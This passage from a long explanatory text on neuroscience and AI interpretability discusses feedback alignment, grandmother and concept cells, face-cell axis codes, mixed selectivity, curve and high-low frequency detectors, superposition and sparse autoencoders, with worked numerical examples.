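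In 2016, Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed that the forward and feedback strengths need not match. Their method, feedback alignment, sends errors back through fixed random weights. If a unit's forward weights to two later units are 0.5 and −0.2, and the errors there are 2 and 1, backpropagation gives the unit an error of 0.8, before multiplying by f′. Random feedback weights of 0.3 and 0.1 give 0.7, which has the same sign and so still changes the unit's incoming weights in a useful direction. At first the signs agree partly by chance, but training changes the forward weights in a way that makes agreement more common.

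Feedback alignment works on small problems, but Sergey Bartunov and colleagues found in 2018 that it did much worse than backpropagation on ImageNet. Another solution lets the feedback weights learn. If a forward weight and its feedback partner change by the same amount at each step, and also lose 1 per cent of their value, the difference between them falls below 1 per cent of its original size within 500 steps. Mohamed Akrout and colleagues used this method in 2019 and came close to backpropagation's accuracy on ImageNet. The method removes the need to copy weights, but the forward and feedback synapses still have to receive the same learning signals.

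Standard backpropagation has other difficulties as a model of learning in the cortex. It uses error signals only to change weights, whereas feedback in the cortex also changes how neurons fire. A firing rate also cannot directly represent a negative error, because it cannot fall below zero. Some models address these problems by carrying errors in separate neurons or in separate parts of a neuron's dendrites, but no experiment has shown that the cortex computes the errors that backpropagation requires.

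Local learning rules avoid the long return path by changing each synapse using only nearby signals, as the competition rule for the two eyes does. Two recent examples are CLAPP, from Bernd Illing and colleagues, and a rule by Manu Halvagal and Friedemann Zenke that makes a layer's responses to successive moments more alike while keeping them varied overall. Yerxa, Chung and Simoncelli (2026), in *Modeling Visual Cortex by Maximizing Layer-wise Multiscale Manifold Capacity*, point out that such methods have mostly failed to improve predictions of real neurons' responses.

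### Training each stage separately

Yerxa and colleagues' video-trained network, described earlier among the models of V1, is a version of AlexNet with 64 first-layer filters and three stages, which represent V1, V2 and V4. Each stage has its own objective, and no error signals pass between stages. The network learns without labels from eight-frame videos in which the view slides from one part of a photograph to another.

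At each stage, the responses to a frame form a vector, which is scaled to length 1. Averaging these vectors over the frames of a video gives the video's centroid. Training maximises the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of a matrix containing the centroids of many videos. This is a simplified way of increasing manifold capacity, the number of groups of responses that a simple classifier could separate.

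An example with two videos and two response values shows what the objective rewards.

| Responses | Centroids | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|
| Steady within each video, same for both | (1, 0) and (1, 0) | 1.41 |
| Steady within each video, different between them | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2 |
| Changing by 120 degrees within each video, with different averages | (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5) | 1 |

The norm is largest when responses stay the same within a video and differ between videos, so the objective combines the two requirements for a feature detector, invariance and selectivity. The first stage averages over two frames and a small part of the image, the second over four frames and a larger part, and the third over all eight frames and nearly the whole image. Early stages therefore have an easier task than later ones.

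Besides the V1 neurons, the tests covered 103 neurons in V2 and 211 in V4. In all three areas, the model predicted responses better than an AlexNet trained to classify images, and about as well as one trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input. Predictions became slightly worse when the team let errors pass between stages, and also when only the last stage had an objective. A network can therefore predict cortical responses well without an error signal that passes through all its stages.

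The V1 results were the least informative about learning. Training AlexNet on labels made its predictions of V1 only modestly better than those it made with random weights, and hand-designed filters with simple-cell and complex-cell operations predicted V1 better than every learned model did.

The method also falls short of a biological learning rule. Each stage still uses backpropagation through one or two convolutional layers and a small additional network that computes the objective, so weight transport remains a problem over short distances. Yerxa and colleagues acknowledge that the nuclear norm has no obvious counterpart in models of neural circuits, and a brain would also have to compare responses to many videos at once or remember them.

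## Single cells and populations: faces, people and mixed selectivity

Hubel and Wiesel suggested that later cells could combine the outputs of complex cells until one of them responded to a whole shape. If the brain repeated this step often enough, it would have cells that each respond to one familiar person or object. The alternative is a population code, in which many neurons together represent a person and each also responds to other people. Physiologists have looked for evidence mainly in the inferior temporal cortex (IT) of monkeys, where some cells respond to faces, and in the human medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory that includes the hippocampus and the amygdala.

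### Grandmother cells and the neuron doctrine

In 1890 the psychologist William James imagined a "pontifical" cell on which all the others converge and to which consciousness belongs. The physiologist Charles Sherrington rejected the idea in 1940 in favour of a "million-fold democracy" of cells. *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (Gross, 2002) credits the first serious modern version of the idea to the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski, who in 1967 extended Hubel and Wiesel's hierarchy to "gnostic units", cells that each represent one complete perception, such as a face, a hand or an emotional expression. He proposed that the units for different kinds of object lie in separate areas of cortex, partly because brain damage can leave a person unable to recognise faces but still able to recognise other things.

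The popular name "grandmother cell" comes from a story that Lettvin, who had led the frog experiments, told his students at MIT around 1969. In the story, a neurosurgeon finds some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother and destroys them in the brain of Portnoy, the hero of a Philip Roth novel. Portnoy still remembers his father and the blintzes he ate on Thursdays, but not the mother who cooked them. The surgeon then moves on to grandmother cells.

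In a 1972 paper, Barlow proposed a "neuron doctrine" for perception that fell between the positions of James and Sherrington. Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow* lists its five claims. The first is that single cells are the right level at which to explain perception. The second is that the sensory system represents a stimulus as completely as it can with as few active neurons as possible. The third is that development and experience match each neuron to a pattern that recurs in the input. The fourth is that perception corresponds to the activity of a few high-level neurons, each of which represents something about as complex as the meaning of a word. The fifth, which he had suggested in 1969, is that faster firing means greater certainty that the pattern is present.

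Barlow thought that one cell could not represent everything a person sees in a grandmother, so he proposed a sparse code, in which a few cells together represent her. He called them cardinal cells because there are more cardinals than popes, and cardinals rank lower.

### Too many objects, and cells that die

A common objection to grandmother cells is that there are too many things to recognise for each to have its own cell. A brain could represent far more things by using combinations of cells. Thirty cells that are each either active or silent can produce about a billion patterns, but could represent only 30 things if each cell stood for one.

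| Code | Different patterns from 30 cells |
|---|---|
| One cell active at a time | 30 |
| Five cells active at a time | 142,506 |
| Any combination of cells | 1,073,741,824 |

The densest code has the most patterns, but if two objects appear together and activate both of their patterns, the result is identical to the pattern for some third object. A sparse code avoids most of these confusions and still has thousands of times as many patterns as a code with one cell per object.

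A brain would soon run out of cells if it needed a separate one for every view, size and position of every object. The shortage is less serious if the cells are invariant, because an adult may recognise only 10,000 to 30,000 different things and the human medial temporal lobe has about a billion neurons. It is harder to explain how grandmother cells could represent something new, since no cell can already be tuned to an object that the animal has never encountered.

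Critics also object that a person would forget their grandmother if the one cell for her died. But neither Konorski nor Lettvin proposed a single cell, and losing a few of 18,000 copies would make no difference. *Grandmother cells: much ado about nothing* (2016) notes that there is no reported case of a patient who lost the ability to recognise just one familiar object. This is fairly weak evidence against grandmother cells, because a stroke or an injury destroys cells that lie close together. It could remove the ability to recognise only one person if all the cells for that person were in one place and the cells for everyone else were somewhere else.

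For years, physiologists had no good evidence for grandmother cells and no worked-out theory to replace the idea. *The Value of Failure in Science* (Barwich, 2019) quotes Hubel and Wiesel, who doubted that such a cell exists but had "no good alternative to offer".

### Face cells and face patches

From 1969 onwards, Gross and his colleagues reported the first candidates, neurons in the IT cortex of monkeys that fired selectively to hands or faces. Konorski regarded them as the gnostic units he had proposed. Other laboratories confirmed the face cells in the 1980s.

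Even the most selective of these cells usually fire to several individual faces, more strongly to some than to others, so most are not grandmother cells in the strict sense. Physiologists found little good evidence for cells selective for fruit, branches or other things that matter to monkeys. Gross suggests that faces need a specialised population of cells because they are very alike and a monkey has to tell them apart, whereas it rarely needs to distinguish one banana from another.

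Face cells also cluster. In 2006, Doris Tsao, Winrich Freiwald and colleagues used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which detects changes in blood flow, to find areas of macaque cortex that respond more to faces than to other objects. They then recorded from single neurons in the largest of these face patches in two monkeys. Of the neurons that responded to images, 97 per cent were strongly selective for faces.

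A later recording suggests that the patches may be more mixed. In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) recorded from many neurons at once. Only 54.5 per cent of 310 visually responsive cells in the middle lateral patch (ML) passed their threshold for face selectivity. The two studies used different criteria and images, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

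Freiwald, Tsao and Livingstone (2009), in *A face feature space in the macaque temporal lobe*, investigated which differences between faces these cells respond to. The cells were sensitive to the geometry of facial features, such as the distance between the eyes. Most had ramp-shaped tuning, meaning that their firing rate rose or fell steadily from one extreme of a feature to the other rather than peaking at a value in between. This tuning is better suited to measuring any face than to detecting one particular face, since a cell that did the latter should respond most to that face's own measurements.

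### Measuring faces along axes

Chang and Tsao (2017), in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, turned this observation into a general rule. They described each face with 50 numbers. Half of the numbers gave its shape, such as the positions of the eyes, nose and mouth, and the other half gave its appearance, the shading and texture that remain when differences in shape are removed. According to The Scientist's *Primates Use Simple Code to Recognize Faces*, they generated 2,000 faces in this way. A face cell's firing rate then followed a simple formula, which *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* gives as

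r = c·f + c₀

Here f is the list of 50 features, c₀ is a constant, and c is a list of weights that defines the cell's preferred axis, the direction in face space along which its response grows fastest. This is the same weighted sum that an artificial unit computes, but the inputs are properties of a whole face instead of points of light.

An example with two features shows the limits of what one cell can signal. Let f₁ be the distance between the eyes and f₂ the roundness of the chin, both measured in standard deviations from the average face. Cell A fires at 20 + 4f₁ + 4f₂ spikes per second, and cell B at 20 + 4f₁ − 4f₂.

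| Face | f₁ | f₂ | Cell A | Cell B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close-set eyes, round chin | −2 | +2 | 20 | 4 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Wide-set eyes, pointed chin | +2 | −2 | 20 | 36 |
| Wide-set eyes, round chin | +2 | +2 | 36 | 20 |

Cell A responds identically to the top three faces, although they look very different, because the faces differ only along a direction at right angles to the cell's axis. The two cells' responses together identify every face, since f₁ = (A + B − 40) / 8 and f₂ = (A − B) / 8.

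With 50 features, each cell has one direction that changes its response and 49 that do not. Caltech called these 49 directions a "49-dimensional null space" in its announcement of the study. Chang and Tsao tested the prediction by constructing faces that looked very different but should produce the same response in a particular cell. The cell did respond the same way to these faces, which is strong evidence against the idea that it represents one person.

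The researchers also estimated the 50 features from the firing rates and used them to redraw the faces that the monkeys had seen. Scientific American's *How We Save Face* reports that 205 cells, 106 in one patch and 99 in another, were enough for accurate reconstructions. Fifty noiseless cells with sufficiently different axes would be enough, but real cells' responses vary from trial to trial, so extra cells improve the estimate.

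News reports described the result as cracking the brain's code for faces. Rossion and Taubert (2017) reject that description in a commentary on the paper. They point out that physiologists had long known that face cells respond differently to different faces and had already proposed a population code, so the grandmother cell was a straw man. This criticism applies more to the novelty of the conclusion than to the formula, which makes specific predictions that earlier accounts did not. However, a successful reconstruction shows only that the cells contain the information, not that the monkey uses it in the same way. Electrical stimulation of face patches, which distorts how faces look, gives more direct evidence.

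A similar code may exist outside the face patches. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* compares the face axes with V4 neurons whose responses change gradually as images go from one kind to another.

### An axis that changes after a tenth of a second

Shi and colleagues found that a cell's axis differs between faces and other objects, whereas the formula assumes that it stays the same. They recorded from two face patches in three macaques that looked at 1,525 faces and 1,392 other objects, each for 150 milliseconds. To place all the images in one space, they ran them through AlexNet and reduced the activity in one of its late layers to 60 numbers per image. They then fitted two axes to each cell, one from its responses to objects and one from its responses to faces. If the cell had a single fixed axis, the two should match.

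Each cell's object axis and face axis were hardly aligned. Nearly all the object axes pointed towards the part of the space where faces lie, so the cells fired more to objects that were more face-like. The face axes of the same cells pointed in many different directions.

Refitting the axes in 20-millisecond windows showed why. Between about 50 and 100 milliseconds after a face appeared, a cell's face axis matched its object axis, and the cell in effect measured how face-like the image was. Then, in less than 20 milliseconds, the axes of the whole population changed, which did not happen in response to objects. In ML, 62 per cent of cells reversed direction along the two main dimensions of the space. They also became sensitive to finer differences between faces.

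The early and late responses suit different tasks. The early axes are similar from cell to cell, which helps the population detect a face but makes many cells redundant. The late axes are more varied. When the team reconstructed and identified faces from the responses, early activity gave better results with few cells, and late activity with many. A decoder trained on early responses failed completely on late ones, and vice versa.

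Shi and colleagues suspect that connections between nearby cells cause the switch. A simulated network with lateral inhibition reproduced the reversal, but they have not shown that the same mechanism operates in monkeys. Feedback from the second patch, AM, is an unlikely cause because AM switched later than ML. A strong response alone does not trigger the switch. Pictures of animal bodies without visible faces made the cells fire more than some faces did, but the axes stayed the same. The work changes the account of what a face cell measures, but the code remains distributed in both phases.

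### Human cells that respond to one person

The best candidates for grandmother cells come from people with severe epilepsy. Before surgery, doctors sometimes implant electrodes to find where the seizures begin, and patients can take part in experiments while they wait. In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported recordings from the medial temporal lobes of eight patients. Each patient first looked at about 90 pictures of people, animals, objects and landmarks. The team identified the pictures that made a cell fire, and in a later session showed the patient several other pictures of the same people and things.

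They recorded from 993 cells or small clusters of cells whose spikes they could not separate. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 responded to different pictures of the same person or thing. One cell fired in response to all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own and to none of 80 others. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry and to her written name. In later experiments, a cell responded to pictures of the *Star Wars* character Luke Skywalker and to his name, both written and spoken. A photograph and a printed name share no useful visual features, so responding to both must depend on what the patient has learned. Researchers call these neurons concept cells.

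According to the review *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, such neurons respond on average to only 1 to 3 per cent of the pictures shown. Researchers can tell from their activity who is in a picture, but usually not which picture of that person the patient is looking at. In one session, 45 per cent of a hippocampal cell's spikes were responses to a picture of Stonehenge.

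Longer testing showed that some concept cells respond to more than one thing. The next day, the Jennifer Aniston cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, another actress in *Friends*. The Luke Skywalker cell also responded to Yoda.

These extra responses are probably only a small sample of what each cell responds to. In 2006 Stephen Waydo and colleagues estimated that a typical neuron in the region responds to about half a per cent of the things a person knows. For someone who can recognise 10,000 to 30,000 things, that is 50 to 150 things per cell. A short experiment would miss nearly all of them. Suppose a cell responds to 100 out of 20,000 things, and the experimenter shows 100 of the 20,000 at random. The cell has a 61 per cent chance of responding to none, a 30 per cent chance of responding to one and a 9 per cent chance of responding to more. Of such cells, about three-quarters of those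 that responded at all would seem to respond to only one person or thing.

Half a per cent of a billion neurons is five million cells for each concept, and later estimates are around a million or fewer. Even the later estimates may be too high, because experimenters mostly use pictures of things the patient knows well, which activate more cells than unfamiliar things do. They are also unlikely to find the right picture for the most selective cells.

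### Building concept cells from face axes

Researchers have recently begun to connect these cells to the axis code. Cao (2025) contrasts a feature-based model, in which many neurons each respond to features that different faces share, with an exemplar-based model, in which a few highly selective neurons represent each person. The two models could describe successive stages of processing. *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe* reports that many sites in the visual cortex of the human temporal lobe encode axes, while neurons in the amygdala and hippocampus respond to faces or objects within one region of the space that those axes define.

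In the example with two face cells, a later cell might fire only when A is between 15 and 25 and B is above 30. It would respond to the face with wide-set eyes and a pointed chin, and to similar faces, but not to the others in the table. A highly selective cell can therefore get all its information from cells that are not selective for any individual.

This model explains why a cell might respond to two people who look alike, perhaps including Aniston and Kudrow. It does not explain why a cell would respond to both Luke Skywalker and Yoda, who look nothing alike, or to a spoken name, because those responses depend on associations from memory.

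The hippocampus does not seem to use a sparse code for everything. *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* analysed 721 neurons in 24 people and found that information about five categories of picture was spread across many cells. This does not contradict the earlier results, because a category is much broader than a person. *Neuronal allocation and sparse coding of episodic memories in the human hippocampus* looked for a pattern in which a few neurons respond strongly to a studied item while the rest respond little, and found it only for items that the person later remembered and that had raised the neurons' firing during study. Sparse responses may therefore depend on whether a memory forms, as well as on what the person is looking at.

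### Mixed selectivity

Concept cells and face cells respond to something an experimenter can name or measure. Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain involved in planning and memory, respond instead to combinations of conditions. For example, a neuron might respond to one object only during one kind of task and only after a certain other object has appeared. Physiologists call this mixed selectivity.

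A task with two variables shows how such cells can be useful. A monkey must press a lever for a face under rule 0 and for any other image under rule 1. Let x be 1 for a face and 0 otherwise, and let y be the rule number. The monkey should press when exactly one of x and y is 1, a condition called exclusive or.

Suppose one cell signals x, another signals y, and a later neuron triggers the press if w₁x + w₂y is above a threshold θ. The monkey should press when only one variable is 1, so w₁ and w₂ must each be larger than θ. It should not press when both variables are 0, which makes the sum 0, so θ cannot be negative. But then w₁ + w₂ is also larger than θ, so any weights that produce the two correct presses also produce a wrong one when both variables are 1.

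Adding a cell that fires only for a face under rule 1, with the response xy, helps because it gives the later neuron an input that is not a weighted sum of x and y. A cell that responds to x + y would not help, because its response is already such a sum.

| Image | Rule | x | y | xy | x + y − 2xy | Press? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not a face | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Face | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
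| Not a face | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Face | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |

There are 16 ways to assign "press" or "don't press" to the four situations. A readout of the x and y cells can produce 14 of them, and the extra cell makes all 16 possible. It adds the last two because its response is nonlinear, meaning it is not just the sum of an effect of the image and an effect of the rule.

In 2013, Mattia Rigotti and colleagues looked for this advantage in recordings from 237 prefrontal neurons in two monkeys. The monkeys saw two objects in turn and had to remember both objects and their order. Four possible first objects, three possible second objects and two kinds of memory test made 24 conditions. The researchers added noise to the data so that no neuron's average response differed between the two tests. A decoder that used the whole population could still identify which test the monkey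 was doing, because the information remained in the neurons' responses to particular combinations.

They then estimated the number of dimensions in the population's activity, which determines how many ways a simple readout can sort the conditions. The estimate reached the maximum of 24, but only after they enlarged the population with artificial neurons based on the recorded ones. Simulated neurons that each responded to only one variable gave fewer than 8 dimensions.

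When the monkeys made mistakes in one of the tests, their neurons' activity had fewer dimensions. A decoder could still identify both objects from that activity, so the monkeys had probably not forgotten them. When the researchers removed the nonlinear part of the responses, the number of dimensions no longer differed between correct and incorrect trials. This links mixed selectivity to performance, but a lapse of attention could have disturbed both. A drawback of nonlinear mixing is that it makes neurons more sensitive to changes irrelevant to the task.

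A grandmother cell can also have mixed selectivity. A neuron that fired in only one of the 24 conditions would respond nonlinearly to a combination, and 24 such neurons, one for each condition, would provide all 24 dimensions. Rigotti's team ruled out this arrangement for their data because most neurons were active in many conditions.

### What the two sides now accept

Some researchers still defend the term "grandmother cell". Roy (2013), in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, argues that the brain uses such cells widely, and cites Barlow's later view that physiologists can now record from them reliably. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers has also defended them. Opponents include David Plaut and James McClelland, who favour distributed codes, and Quian Quiroga, although his recordings are the best evidence for grandmother cells.

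Defenders of the grandmother cell accept that many cells represent each person and that a cell may respond, more weakly, to other things. Opponents accept that some human neurons are extremely selective and keep their preference across pictures and names. The two sides still disagree about whether one neuron's activity has a definite meaning by itself or only as part of a pattern. Barwich blames some of the confusion on the term, which leaves unclear whether the cell responds to one's own grandmother or to any grandmother, and whether it would also respond to her voice. Artificial networks have revived the question of whether single units have meaning by themselves, because some of their units respond to one concept while others take part in superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units.

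More recordings of the same kind cannot settle whether a cell responds to only one thing, because no experimenter can show a patient everything. Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Letting the Neural Code Speak* that limited testing can also make a neuron look less selective than it is, because the few hundred or few thousand images in an experiment may include nothing close to what it responds to best.

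## Feature detectors inside trained networks

Artificial networks are far easier to test than brains, because a researcher can run a million images through one, read every weight and remove any unit. Much of the early work used InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers introduced in 2014. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed studying it one unit and one connection at a time, much as biologists study cells. Their main examples include units that detect curves and units that detect a border between fine and coarse texture.

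### Methods borrowed from physiology

Researchers measure an artificial unit's tuning curve the way physiologists measure a neuron's. They also run a large collection of photographs through the network and pick out the ones that excite the unit most. This search is a more thorough version of the trial and error that Hubel and Wiesel used on complex cells.

The strongest photographs can mislead. Many of those that most excite one curve unit in InceptionV1 show clocks, so the unit could pass for a clock detector. Feature visualisation reduces this risk by synthesising an image. It starts with random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels by

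x ← x + η ∂y/∂x

where x is the image, y is the unit's output and η is the size of the step. Backpropagation supplies the derivative, but here the weights stay fixed and the pixels change. For a single filter, y = w·x and the derivative is w, so the noise gradually turns into a copy of the filter. For a unit in a later layer, the derivative changes along with the image.

Each pattern emerges from the noise because it raises the unit's output, so the resulting image shows what causes the unit to respond, not just what correlates with its response. However, this image is an extreme case and may not resemble those that excite the unit only moderately, so researchers use it alongside photographs.

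In ablation, a researcher sets a unit's output to zero and measures how the network's behaviour changes. Unlike the lesions in toads, ablation removes only the chosen unit.

### Curve detectors

Mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1, has ten units that respond to curves, each most strongly at a different orientation. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) tested them in *Curve Detectors* with all of these methods except ablation. When the team rotated a photograph that excited one unit, that unit's response faded and the next unit's grew. Simple drawings of curves excited the units even more than photographs did, with responses up to 24 standard deviations above a unit's average. Changes in colour and brightness made little difference, and the units responded to curves with a wide range of radii.

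To check whether one of these units detects only curves, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the unit's responses. The images that excited it strongly were nearly all curves at the right orientation. But the unit fired in only 11 per cent of cases, usually weakly, and many of the images that excited it weakly had no obvious curve. When responses are weighted by strength, clear and imperfect curves account for 55 per cent of the unit's output. The team attributes the rest to faint curves that Cammarata missed and to noise. The units are also fragile, since a barely visible change in a curve can shift the response by several standard deviations.

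The weights show that these units get their main inputs from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in earlier layers, which are themselves built from edge detectors. A set of 5 × 5 weights connects each earlier unit to each later one. If the two respond most strongly to similar orientations, the positive weights form an arc, so the later unit responds when short pieces of curve lie along that arc, tangent to it. If they respond most strongly to opposite orientations, the weights along the arc are negative.

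A simplified version has three positions, each with detectors for rising, level and falling lines. A unit that detects arches has weights of +1 for a rising line on the left, a level line in the middle and a falling line on the right. It has weights of −1 for a falling line on the left and a rising line on the right.

| Shape | Left | Middle | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch | +1 | +1 | +1 | 3 |
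| Level line | 0 | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rising line | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Upside-down arch | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

The level line produces a weak response because it matches the arch at one point. The real units also respond weakly to some straight edges.

The same team tested this explanation by building curve detectors with hand-set weights. *Curve Circuits* (2021) reports that these detectors responded much like the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations. This is stronger evidence than a tuning curve, because an explanation that left out an important part of the mechanism would probably not have produced working detectors.

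### High-low frequency detectors

Researchers expected to find curve detectors, since physiologists had already found similar cells in animals, but not the 15 units in the layer before mixed3b that respond to fine texture on one side and coarse or smooth texture on the other. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) reports that these units often respond to photographs of a sharp object, such as a hummingbird's head feathers, against a blurred background. They also respond to changes of texture within an object, so they do not detect boundaries as such. Each unit prefers a limited range of orientations, and together the units cover the full circle.

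The weights are evidence that the network builds a high-low frequency unit by combining detectors of fine texture on one side with detectors of coarse texture on the other, rather than by lining up earlier units that already detect a change of texture in one direction. If a unit prefers fine texture on the left, one group of inputs excites it from the left and inhibits it from the right, and a second group does the opposite. The same two groups supply all the high-low frequency units, in different spatial arrangements.

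To check what the groups detect, the researchers split the weights mathematically into two combinations of earlier units and measured a tuning curve for each. One combination responded to fine patterns and the other to coarse ones, and both mostly ignored orientation. If F and C are the responses to fine and coarse texture on each side, a simplified unit computes

y = f(F_left − F_right + C_right − C_left)

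where f replaces negative totals with zero.

| Left side | Right side | Calculation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | Coarse | 1 − 0 + 1 − 0 | 2 |
| Fine | Fine | 1 − 1 + 0 − 0 | 0 |
| Coarse | Coarse | 0 − 0 + 1 − 1 | 0 |
| Coarse | Fine | 0 − 1 + 0 − 1 = −2 | 0 |

The unit compares two regions much as a centre-surround cell does, but it compares their texture instead of their brightness.

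In the next layer, boundary detectors combine these units with detectors of edges and colour contrast. Many boundary detectors give similar weights to a high-low frequency unit and its mirror image, so they respond whichever side has the finer texture. Eight of the 20 units in that layer with the strongest connections to the high-low frequency detectors help to detect boundaries.

Both families also occur in other convolutional networks, including AlexNet and a version of the much deeper ResNet. In four networks, the high-low frequency units lie between 29 and 33 per cent of the way through the layers. Researchers have since found cells with similar preferences in mouse V1. Olah and colleagues called their evidence across networks anecdotal, and it covers only convolutional networks. For transformers, the best recent evidence comes from broader studies of shared units and orientation tuning.

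### Superposition

Many units are harder to explain. One unit in a late layer of InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images synthesised to activate it show eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, with no apparent feature in common. Such units, which researchers call polysemantic, are very common in language models. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to describe 307,000 units in GPT-2, in which short explanations written by GPT-4 captured more than half the variation in activity for only 5,203 units.

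An example from InceptionV1 suggests why this happens. One of its units detects cars from windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the network spreads this car signal over several units that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues proposed that the network needs fewer units this way. Cars and dogs seldom appear in the same place, so later layers can usually distinguish which of the two caused the activity. This is called superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions of activity.

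For example, a layer with two units can represent three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The layer's activity is the sum of the directions of the active features. To read out a feature, a later unit multiplies each unit's activity by the matching component of that feature's direction, adds the products, and replaces the sum with zero if it is negative.

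| Active features | Activity of the two units | Readouts | After the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that is active alone is recovered perfectly. When two are active, each loses half its strength, and when three are active, they cancel out. This interference matters little if features are rarely active. If each is active 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, then about 99 per cent of the time that any feature is active, it is the only one.

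The triangle needs the threshold. Without it, each feature, when active alone, would produce a squared error of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, for a total of 1.5 across all three. Storing two features at right angles and dropping the third would be better, with a total error of 1. With the threshold, the triangle has no error when only one feature is active.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that training can find such arrangements. Its small networks had to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then restore it. Given five features and two dimensions, a network kept only the two most important features when all five were usually active. When features were rarely active, it stored more than two, and if all five were equally important, their directions formed a regular pentagon. Because the researchers made up the features, they could be certain that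 superposition had occurred, but they were unsure how much of this geometry applies to real networks.

A unit can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose two units store two features along the directions (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7). Each unit responds to both features, but the features do not interfere because their directions are at right angles. Superposition requires more features than dimensions. It makes connections harder to interpret, because overlapping directions can create weights between unrelated features. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes this as a central obstacle to explaining how a whole network works, as opposed to how it handles one input.

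### Sparse autoencoders

If a layer stores features in overlapping directions, researchers need a way to find them. The most widely used tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds a layer's activity from a few features chosen from a large set. It closely resembles the method that Olshausen and Field used to learn edge filters from photographs.

| | Sparse coding | Sparse autoencoder |
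|---|---|---|
| Input | Brightness I(p) at each point of a patch | Activity x(k) of each unit in a layer |
| What training minimises | Σ_p [I(p) − Σ_i a_i φ_i(p)]² + λ Σ_i S(a_i / σ) | Σ_k [x(k) − b(k) − Σ_i c_i d_i(k)]² + λ Σ_i c_i |
| Coefficients | Positive or negative | Zero or positive |
| How it finds them | Adjusts them for each patch until they settle | Calculates them in one step |

Each d_i is a feature's direction, c_i is the amount of that feature, and b is a constant. The one-step calculation, called the encoder, is

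c = f(W(x − b) + b′)

where f replaces negative values with zero, and training sets the weights W and the biases b′. As in sparse coding, training also keeps the length of each pattern under control.

In 2020, Cammarata and colleagues noticed gaps in the range of orientations covered by InceptionV1's ten curve detectors, and thought that units responding to two different curves might help to fill them. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders on the same network and found additional curve features, some with preferred orientations inside the gaps. Because the gaps were already known, these features are better evidence than a feature that only looks meaningful after it is found.

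Sparse autoencoders also have several known failures, one of which is that the sparsity penalty makes coefficients too small. For a single feature of strength 1, training minimises (1 − c)² + λc, where c is the coefficient and λ is the weight of the penalty, which gives c = 1 − λ/2. In 2024, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI avoided this by removing the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the largest coefficients. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind changed the encoder to compute separately whether a feature is present and how strong it is.

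The one-step encoder is another weakness. In the triangle example, a readout that is correct when one feature is active gives 0.5 and 0.5 when two are active. Sparse coding limited to positive coefficients would recover values close to 1 and 1, because it keeps adjusting the coefficients until they account for the whole activity, but it needs much more computation for every input.

Features can also have gaps. David Chanin and colleagues found in 2024 that a feature for words beginning with a certain letter may fail to respond to one such word, because a feature for that specific word also encodes its first letter. Training encourages these gaps because the penalty is lower when one feature is active instead of two. Bart Bussmann and colleagues reduced the problem in 2025 by training small sets of features nested inside larger ones, so that the general features have to reconstruct the input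 without the specific ones.

Other results raise doubts about whether the features belong to the network. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same data from different random starting points, and in one large case only about 30 per cent of the features matched. Thomas Heap and colleagues found that features from transformers with random weights seemed about as easy to interpret as those from trained transformers. A list of features that look sensible is therefore weak evidence about what training has produced.

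In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that a simple classifier trained on a model's activity detected harmful requests better than sparse autoencoder features. Kenny Peng and colleagues replied that autoencoders are more useful for discovering unknown concepts than for detecting known ones. This defence is reasonable, but each discovery then needs a separate test, such as an ablation or a check against the known gaps in the curve family.

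### Units that recur as models grow

A feature that appears in many separately trained networks is less likely to be an accident of one training run. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, looked for units that recur across models, using language models with up to 30 billion weights and vision models with up to 5 billion. They ran the same text or images through two models and calculated the correlation between every unit in one and every unit in the other. They counted two units as a match if each was the other's most strongly correlated counterpart.

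Larger models had more matching units, but the number grew more slowly than the models did:

R = cN^α

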